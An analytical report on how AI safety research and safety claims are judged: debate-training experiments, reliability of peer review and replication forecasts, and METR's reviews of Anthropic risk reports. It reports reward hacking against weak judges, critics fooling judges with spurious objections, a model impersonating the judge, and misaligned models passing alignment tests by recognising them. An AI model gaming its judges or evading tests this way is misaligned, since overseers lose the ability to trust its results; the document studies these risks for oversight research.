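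A critic that can identify the correct verdict may still struggle to convince the judge of it. The researchers trained one critic to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this well. A second critic, trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that its verdict was too hard to change. Better critics may therefore not be enough if the judge stays the same.

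### What the opponent contributes

Critics don't always need training of their own. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute for reinforcement learning. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the generator drew n solutions at random, with replacement, and submitted the one that the judge liked best. In a pool of N solutions ranked from worst to best by the judge, the chance of submitting the one at rank r is

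(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The generator has a 2% chance of producing the judge's favourite among 50 solutions when n is 1, and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n imitates stronger training because it shifts the generator towards whatever the judge rewards. The same calculation can vary the critic's strength independently of the generator's.

The study used 28 problems in programming, formal proof and abstract puzzles. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, another case of reward hacking. Adding an unoptimised critic removed this effect. Optimising the critic as well made no significant difference to the generator's accuracy on any kind of problem. A round of replies helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Arcadia Alignment regards whether to optimise the critic as an open question, because its method couldn't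 detect small improvements.

In early trials of real training, however, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, and concluded that the critic has to be trained alongside the generator. Both results may be right. Choosing among 50 existing solutions can't produce a trick that the model would almost never use, whereas reinforcement learning can start from a rare trick and make it common. A fixed critic might work in the first case but fail in the second. Arcadia Alignment also points out that its method can't detect tricks that a model learns on one problem and applies to others, such as impersonating the judge.

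Another team trained debaters on easier mathematics problems at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, that team's generator became more accurate, but its critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. A generator can improve even while its judge gets worse, because training depends on which solutions receive more reward than others. If a harsh critic cuts the acceptance rate of correct solutions from 90% to 30% and that of wrong ones from 50% to 10%, the judge rejects most correct solutions but still rewards them three times as often as wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think the two experiments may have had different results because of their tasks, since the other team's model could solve most of its problems before training.

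A recent version of the 2018 image experiment suggests a more modest role for the opponent. A weak classifier again saw only a few parts of each picture, chosen by stronger players. When a single player chose the parts, accuracy fell as the player searched harder for evidence that would persuade the classifier. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly level. But debate did little better than averaging the classifier's guesses over random parts, and its advantage largely disappeared once the classifier was trained on evidence chosen by the players. The opponent seemed to act mainly as a regulariser, keeping the first player from extreme choices that exploit the classifier. It did little to help the classifier recognise pictures it couldn't have recognised before.

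Debate would still be useful to a developer as a regulariser, and regularisation may also explain the stable accuracy in the mathematics experiment. In theory, debate could do more, by letting a judge decide questions far beyond its own ability. None of the training experiments distinguishes between these two explanations. The image experiment involved no verbal arguments, so it doesn't show whether debaters could do more by explaining things to a judge.

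### From mathematics to research proposals

A judge can check objections more easily in mathematics than in research proposals. If a critic says that 17 × 24 is not 408, the judge can multiply the numbers. A critic of the honesty proposal can always say that 1,000 propositions are too few or that press statements are unrepresentative, and the judge cannot calculate whether the objection is serious enough to reject the experiment. The mathematics critic rarely won a majority of votes by quibbling about the wording of a problem. A research critic could succeed more often with quibbles, and training would then teach it to produce more of them. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be substantially harder to detect in subjects without verifiable answers.

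The judge's task may have been harder than reviewing research in one respect. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, and a solution can contain a bad step and still end with the correct number. Even after a critic found such a step, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. In a research review, finding a fatal flaw in a proposed experiment could be enough, because the flaw is a reason to reject the proposal whatever result the experiment would produce.

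The closest evidence on research comes from economics, and it isn't encouraging. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havránek and Iršová (2026) gave three AI reports on each of 44 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones) to the paper's authors. The authors ranked the reports by how useful they were for improving the paper, without knowing how each was produced. Havránek and Iršová concluded that debate probably doesn't improve the feedback, "at least for meta-analyses in economics." But the rankings measured usefulness rather than accuracy, and an author may not welcome a report that finds a fatal flaw. The models also collaborated on feedback rather than competing to persuade a judge.

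Kenton and colleagues plan to extend debate training to fuzzy tasks. Because these tasks have no answer key, they suggest training small models with a small judge and using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, to measure whether the work improves. Goel and colleagues used a stronger grader this way to see when their research plans stopped improving. A stronger judge would expose tricks that fool only the small judge. But if both judges overlooked misleading omissions, the model being trained could learn to write honesty experiments that ignore such omissions, and the stronger judge would still rate the work as improved.

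## How well expert reviewers judge research

Experiments with model judges often use human experts' judgements as the answer key, so the key is only as accurate as those judgements. Researchers have tested expert judgement by sending the same papers to separate groups of reviewers, planting errors in manuscripts, and asking experts to predict results that were later checked. Nearly all the evidence comes from machine learning, medicine and the social sciences, and little of it concerns alignment.

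### Two committees for the same papers

The 77% agreement that Leike cited matches the result of a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which repeated one from 2014. Each time, the organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two committees review each paper independently. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second experiment. The reviewers didn't know that a paper had a duplicate, but its authors did and answered both sets of reviews.

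| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |

In both years the committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect (a kappa of roughly 0.33 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021). One committee's verdict still gave some information about the other's. A paper that one committee accepted had an even chance of being accepted by the other, compared with only 15% for a paper that one committee rejected in 2021.

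The committees agreed least about the papers they liked best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. By the organisers' measure, that overlap is only 8% better than random selection. This is a problem for Leike's suggestion that AI researchers with poor taste could keep only their most interesting findings, because someone would have to pick those findings.

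Some of the disagreement was harmless. The organisers showed senior reviewers both sets of reviews for papers that had split the committees, and received comments on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% conceded that the other committee was right. For some papers, however, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, after concluding that each had a fatal flaw. For two more, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

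The experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement because some authors replied in detail only to the reviewers who had given them better scores. Huang (2026) notes in *The Review Lottery* that only these two experiments have measured disagreement between committees directly. Huang estimates from ICLR's public reviews between 2017 and 2025 that two committees there would disagree on 20–25% of papers. The estimate relies on a statistical model, and one version of that model predicted 21.9% for a set of NeurIPS papers on which the real figure was 26.6%.

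### Opinion and later influence

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 experiment, which they had run themselves, to find out why the committees disagreed. They modelled each score as a sum:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + personal opinion

The estimated variance in scores was 1.28 for the part that all reviewers of a paper shared, 0.24 for differences in reviewers' leniency, and 1.27 for opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. After a correction for leniency, these unshared opinions therefore accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

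The estimate that half of the variation in scores is shared between reviewers may be too high. If it were right, the average scores of two separate groups of three reviewers should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, but the two committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, since the model would count a view that spread through one committee as part of the paper's quality.

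Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with the logarithm of the papers' citation counts over the next seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, there was almost no correlation (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. However, accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect. Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of quality, because an influential paper can be wrong.

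Reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing made reviewers more confident and also attracted readers. If so, confidence partly reflects how well a paper is written, and AI systems can write clearly about a badly designed experiment.

They also warn against making consistency the goal. If mistakes are inevitable, they argue, it may be better for different committees to make different ones, so that no type of good paper is always rejected. For safety verdicts, this variety is risky because a developer could consult several panels and choose the verdict it prefers. If each panel independently has a 15% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, a developer who consults five has a 56% chance of getting at least one approval.

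### Errors planted in medical papers

Besides disagreeing about a paper's merits, reviewers can miss most of its serious mistakes. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues published a large test of reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They took three reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper and found, on average, 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 29% to 33%.

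These figures could understate how many errors reviewers can find, because a reviewer who finds two fatal errors may reject the paper without looking for the other seven. But real papers seldom contain nine major errors. If a paper has one, and each reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing it, most reviewers will miss it.

Adding reviewers helps, but less than it would if every error were equally hard to find. In that case, three independent reviewers, each with a 71% chance of missing any given error, would together catch 1 − 0.71³, or 64%, of the errors. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a one-in-twelve chance of finding each of six hard ones. On average, a single reviewer still finds 2.6 of the nine errors, but three together find 97% of the easy errors and 23% of the hard ones, or 48% overall.

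A test of AI reviewers suggests that omissions might be hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the AI systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. The test didn't include human reviewers, but the honesty proposal's failure to consider misleading omissions is a similar flaw, because it also leaves no faulty sentence for a reviewer to notice.

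Training has done little to improve reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, combined four randomised trials with 616 medical reviewers. Depending on the trial, reviewers attended workshops, studied on their own, worked with a mentor or saw editors' ratings of their reviews. Together, the trials showed no effect on review quality, although they differed a good deal and the estimate was very uncertain. In the one trial that measured time, trained reviewers spent 117 minutes on a manuscript and untrained ones 109. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* summarises earlier studies in which short courses failed to raise ratings of review quality or raised them only temporarily. It proposes longer programmes, and practice on test manuscripts that would show how many errors a reviewer can find.

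Choosing better reviewers is also difficult. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. According to *Peer Review*, an overview of the subject, no type of formal training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed. Other research has found that reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology get higher ratings. However, editors' ratings may not track how many errors a reviewer catches.

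*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites a trial in which an additional review, using a checklist based on reporting guidelines, seemed to improve papers slightly, though the result wasn't conclusive. A checklist at least prompts reviewers to look for what a paper leaves out.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so researchers have also looked for errors in published work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used language models to count errors in published AI papers. Such a count can show that reviewers miss errors, but not what share they miss, because it leaves out the errors they caught. Someone also has to confirm that each error the models report is real.

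Two independent reviews of the same work can be used to estimate roughly how many flaws both missed. Suppose one panel finds 12 flaws in a safety case and a second finds 10, with six in common. The second panel found half of the first panel's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total, so the two panels together found 16 and missed about four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. The estimate is too low if some flaws are easier to find than others, because both panels will tend to find the easy ones.

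The method also assumes that the panels agree on what counts as a flaw. At NeurIPS 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical review and the other set flagged 22, with only three in common. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of about 170 papers that deserved a flag. Beygelzimer and colleagues' simpler explanation for the small overlap is that reviewers were unsure what to flag.

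### Ideas before and after the experiment

A reviewer of the honesty proposal has to judge an experiment that nobody has run. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a large blind study in which experts rated research ideas by people and by an AI system. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists among its lessons that such judgements are subjective even for experts, and that an idea that seems novel may no longer seem so after the experiment.

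In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues compared reviewers' scores for research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each one to carry out an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Other researchers then reviewed the results.

| Rating | Average change for AI ideas | Average change for human ideas |
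|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Judging from the proposals alone, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones, with average scores of 6.00 and 4.83. The experimental results didn't support this expectation. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings.

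The way the AI system chose its ideas may explain part of the drop. For the 2024 study, it generated 4,000 ideas for each topic and ranked them in a tournament. This favours ideas that look good on paper, so the winners are likely to be worse than they appear. A developer who has AI agents write thousands of alignment proposals and sends the most promising to human reviewers would have the same problem. The reviewers also had more evidence after the experiments, when they could see the results instead of speculating about whether an idea would work.

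*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests the narrower skill of predicting which of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, will score better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers collected 1,585 test pairs from conference papers newer than their model's training data, and recruited 25 experts for comparison. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs and let it look up related papers. This system was right 64.4% of the time on language-processing research, beating the experts by a large margin, and 77% of the time on the full set. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, did no better than guessing on the full set without this training, even when it could look up the same papers.

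The fine-tuned system was trained on thousands of examples with their outcomes. Few researchers get that much feedback on their guesses, because they carry out only a small share of the ideas they consider. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, with outcomes from public leaderboards. In both studies the correct answer is the idea with the higher benchmark score, so training on their data would not teach a judge to notice that a benchmark measures the wrong thing.

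### Predicting which findings will replicate

The largest body of evidence on experts' predictions is about replication, in which researchers repeat a study with new data. Most projects count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Forecasters read the original study and estimate the chance that the replication will succeed.

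The simplest way to collect forecasts is to survey people and average their answers. In a prediction market, participants instead trade contracts that pay out only if a study replicates. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% will buy at 50 cents on the dollar, which pushes the price up, so the final price serves as the group's forecast. Researchers score both methods by counting how often the forecast was on the correct side of 50%.

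| Findings | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology studies, first market | 71% | 58% |
| 18 economics experiments | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology studies, Many Labs 2 project | 75% | 67% |
| 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* | 86% | 86% |

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), who collected these figures in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, point out that 61% was also the share of the economics experiments that replicated, so someone who had predicted success every time would have done as well. Across 103 findings from four such projects, the markets were correct 73% of the time.

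Forecasters tend to overestimate how many findings will replicate. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, report that in the pooled data, markets overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points and surveys by 12. Their own markets predicted that 70% of 28 well-known psychology findings would replicate, and their survey 65%, but only 57% did. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.43 for the markets and 0.26 for the survey. Chandrashekar and colleagues recommend using forecasts to supplement replications, not replace them.

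### Investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

A project called repliCATS, based at the University of Melbourne, uses small groups instead of markets. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, explain its four-step procedure, known as IDEA:

1. Investigate: each person reads the study alone and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance that it will replicate, with reasons.
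2. Discuss: the group members see one another's estimates and reasons and question them.
3. Estimate: each person privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. Aggregate: a formula combines the second estimates into one forecast.

In the first step, people give their views before anyone else can influence them. Asking for a range is meant to make people consider how they could be wrong. A formula produces the final forecast, so the group doesn't have to reach a consensus and a dominant member can't impose one.

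In a trial at a 2019 psychology conference, five groups of five people each judged 25 findings that researchers had already tried to replicate. They spent about 15 minutes reading each study and 15 discussing it. Their combined forecasts were right for 21 of the 25 findings, or 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 94%. Fraser and colleagues also advise caution because most participants were psychologists judging psychology, and some may have known the results, although the facilitators asked anyone who did to stay out of the discussion.

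A much larger test, the SCORE programme, gave a lower figure. SCORE was funded by the US defence research agency DARPA and set out to measure how far published social science can be trusted. Its teams tried to replicate 164 papers, and 49% replicated successfully, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, report forecasts for 3,000 papers by repliCATS groups and by a separate team that used markets and surveys. On the 37 papers with suitable replications, the market team was typically right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%, a difference of about two papers. The two methods were equally good at ranking papers by how likely they were to replicate, with an AUROC of 0.76 for each.

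SCORE also tried three automated forecasting methods, but none worked consistently. In a later public competition, results varied widely between sets of claims. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Tyner) reports that none of ten teams beat an uninformed forecast of 50% in the first round, all fifteen did in the second, and eight of fifteen did in the third.

The outcomes used to score these forecasts are uncertain, so some forecasts counted as wrong may have been right. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, found significant effects in the original direction for 151 of 274 claims, or 55.1%. But the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the thirteen definitions of success they tried. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, finds that one original study and one replication often don't contain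 enough information to settle whether a result replicated.

### What made the forecasts better

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of procedures. Groups of beginners, mostly undergraduates, and groups of more experienced researchers used the IDEA procedure on 100 claims about behaviour during the pandemic, while a separate team ran markets and surveys on the same claims. Replications later tested 29 of the claims. The last row of the table comes from an earlier experiment with 233 students and members of the public, which Marcoci and colleagues also describe.

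| Change to the procedure | Correct before or without it | Correct after or with it |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion in experienced groups | 69% | 64% |
| Discussion in beginners' groups | 59% | 66% |
| Trading, from a starting price based on the original p-value | 76% | 69% |
| Averaging the five top-ranked forecasters instead of everyone | 72% | 76% |
| Telling laypeople how strong the statistical evidence was | 59% | 67% |

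Most of these differences are small. For the markets and surveys, one claim accounts for 3.4 percentage points, so trading made the forecasts wrong on two more claims, and choosing the top five forecasters made them right on one more. Of the 29 claims, 19 replicated, so always predicting success would have been right 66% of the time. After discussion, neither kind of group did better than that. A simple rule based on the p-value was as good as any of the human methods.

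Discussion seems to help people who know little but not those who know more. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that beginners gain from pooling what each has noticed, while experienced researchers have more settled views. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before reviewers read the authors' replies and discussed the papers, and 0.586 afterwards. This is consistent with Carro and colleagues' finding that discussion among lay judges made no measurable difference.

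None of these studies tested the value of private first estimates separately. That would require comparing groups that record estimates before talking with groups that don't. Fraser and colleagues could compare their groups only with published results for other methods. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes using the IDEA procedure for journal review, which would at least record what each reviewer thought before hearing the others.

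How the estimates are combined can matter more. The repliCATS project has calculated its group forecasts with 38 formulas, and their accuracy on the 37 SCORE papers ranged from 59% to 78%. The Center for Open Science quotes success rates of 76% and 78% for the two human methods, but these come from whichever measure worked best. With so few papers, the best of 38 formulas may have come first by luck, so a team should choose its formula before seeing the outcomes.

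Adding a second, independent panel should make review scores more repeatable, by an amount that can be estimated. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, the average scores of two committees correlated at 0.55. If the organisers had averaged both committees' scores and compared the result with the average from another such pair, the expected correlation would have been 2 × 0.55/(1 + 0.55), or 0.71. Averaging would not remove a bias shared by all four committees.

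In Wintle and colleagues' study, reviewers who gave a wider range of reasons made more accurate forecasts. Better forecasters may simply think of more reasons, so this doesn't show that asking reviewers for more would improve their accuracy. In Marcoci and colleagues' study, neither scores on a statistics test nor experience of research on research predicted accuracy.

### Applying this to alignment research

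Alignment researchers can often repeat their experiments more easily than the social scientists in these studies can. A team can put 1,000 new propositions to the same model much sooner than a psychologist can recruit new participants. The team can therefore test whether the 2% lie rate replicates, and has less need to ask experts to predict the result.

Reviewers face harder questions when the team wants to apply the result to a different model. Evidence from other fields is discouraging, though thin. In one project, experts who had published an average of about 90 papers each predicted the results of five replications of cancer experiments in mice. They forecast success 73% of the time, but none of the five replicated. In another project, experts forecast 22 tests of whether established theories would hold in a new setting, and both a market and a survey were right only 50% of the time.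 The confidence interval runs from about 31% to 69%, so this result doesn't prove that new settings are harder to predict, but it gives little reason to trust a panel that expects a successor model to be as honest as the current one.

Forecasters of replications can also look for a small sample or a p-value just under 0.05, either of which suggests that a finding may be due to chance. These clues won't help with a safety claim. The honesty experiment, for example, has a large sample, and its main weakness is that it may measure the wrong thing. Fraser and colleagues note that a finding can be highly replicable and still be a poor test of the hypothesis behind it.

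Reviewers also need feedback to improve. An alignment team could build a set of examples like the 6,000 pairs of ideas, using questions with measurable outcomes, such as which of two training methods makes a model harder to jailbreak. Reviewers could practise on these to learn how overconfident they are. If they expected 70% of methods to work and 57% did, they could lower their later forecasts accordingly. No such record exists for overall safety assessments, so nobody knows how much to correct those.

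In most of these studies, people wrote the work under review. They see only a handful of reviews a year and can't adapt to their reviewers' weaknesses as a model in training can. The fall in scores for AI-written ideas is a closer comparison, and there the reviewers were too generous even though the system selected ideas without any feedback from them.

One part of SCORE would transfer easily to alignment work because it requires no known answer. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts independently answered the original question from the original data, using methods they chose themselves. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the analyses, found no effect or an unclear one in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. An alignment team could likewise give the transcripts from its honesty experiment to five analysts. If one of them counted misleading omissions as lies and got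 a rate of 15% instead of 2%, the team would learn how much its conclusion depended on its definition. However, SCORE researchers found that different measures of a paper's credibility were only weakly related. A result that all five analysts confirmed could still fail with new prompts, so the team would have to test that separately.

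## How AI developers and outside reviewers judge safety claims

AI developers have to decide whether their models are safe before anyone has established how reliable the reviewers are. They publish their reasons mainly in system cards, which describe the tests run on a new model, and risk reports, which argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Some developers also let outsiders review these arguments. The fullest public record of such reviews involves Anthropic and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models.

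### An argument that no hidden misalignment exists

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the overall safety of Claude Mythos 5 and other models. One of its main claims is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Its experiments with deliberately adversarial training and its examination of how it trained these particular models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.

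Each of the four claims is weaker than the conclusion, so the conclusion depends heavily on how they combine. Suppose that "somewhat unlikely" means a 25% chance of misalignment before testing, that an aligned model always passes the tests, and that a misaligned one passes a fifth of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment is (0.25 × 0.2)/(0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75), or about 6%. If misaligned models pass half the time because they often recognise the tests, the chance is about 14%. Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of the assessment, but readers still have to judge how much it should lower their confidence.

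The same part of the report includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well find gaps in the reasoning, but its opinion is poor evidence of whether Claude models can be trusted, since that is the question under review.

METR also reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer with only the report can ask how "somewhat unlikely" became "very unlikely", but can't check the test transcripts to see whether Anthropic summarised them fairly.

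### Asking the staff

Sometimes a developer's tests stop producing useful results, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic's safety policy requires stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 4, for a model that can do enough AI research on its own. The AI commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company could no longer use its usual methods to rule out that the model had this ability, and relied on a survey of employees instead. He thought the decision to release was correct but that the process behind it had broken down.

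Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a survey of sixteen employees, which the company used again in a risk report that month. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) identifies the employees' answers as the main basis for Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

In its review of the original report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the framing of the survey questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. This bias suggests that people are poor at judging a model's contribution from daily use, but it doesn't by itself explain a mistaken "no", because it would lead employees to overrate the model.

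Even sixteen unanimous answers would establish little. If the sixteen were a random sample of staff, up to 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, by the calculation used earlier for planted flaws, or 18% excluding the missing answer. These figures limit only how many staff might disagree, not the chance that the model can do the research.

METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low. By May, METR's own evaluations had shown that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and there were no public reports that it had automated one. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review that accounted for the expected changes, but advised readers to rely on the first review. Earlier in the year, METR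 (2026) had also reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what the company changed after criticism.

Employees' impressions also featured in the debate over a later model, Claude Mythos, which staff reportedly credited with making them four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what that number means. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would value having the model as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without AI. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely. An employee might instead be thinking only of the tasks they hand to the model. If those tasks are half of the job and become four times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 62.5% of the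 original time, which is a speed-up of 1.6 times.

Later system cards draw on other kinds of evidence. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, argues that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This is reasonable if the assessment of the stronger model was sound, but any mistake in that assessment carries over. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 included an outside opinion from METR (2026), based mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, including one of open-ended research and one of conceptual argument.

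### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's most thorough review so far covers the pace of research at Anthropic, but not whether the company's models are aligned. The pace still matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to examine each model. If progress that used to take six months now takes three, reviewers have to work twice as fast or check less.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment included about fifteen interviews with employees. METR also examined data on training, computing power, staffing and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the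 Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores:

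| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this share substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the rate has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2.

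Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't discuss, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

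Outsiders can check some of the rest, for instance by comparing the scores of released models. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace. Mowshowitz considers that argument untenable once unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those models.

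The missing evidence matters more because people who see it may interpret it differently. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Reviewers can disagree even about a text they have all read, as the NeurIPS committees did. Only one outside group has seen this material, so nobody knows whether a second would reach the same estimate.

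Access to private material helped METR catch a misleading impression in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate for that figure, but "about 2" would have told readers more.

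The wording mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but find it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving only a personal reading of the assessment and the policy, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. Reviewers can therefore accept a company's judgment of the danger but dispute whether a rule applies.

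### Reviews of other developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might deliberately cause harm. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work, more than twenty times as many people as Anthropic had asked about Opus 4.6.

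When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to reveal whether anything might have made the test results misleading. METR reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence in the results. A checklist is an easy way to bring out facts that an outsider wouldn't think to look for, but it relies on the company to answer truthfully. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, METR reviewed the company's methods and later published its recommendations and what OpenAI did about them, which gives readers more information than an endorsement alone would.

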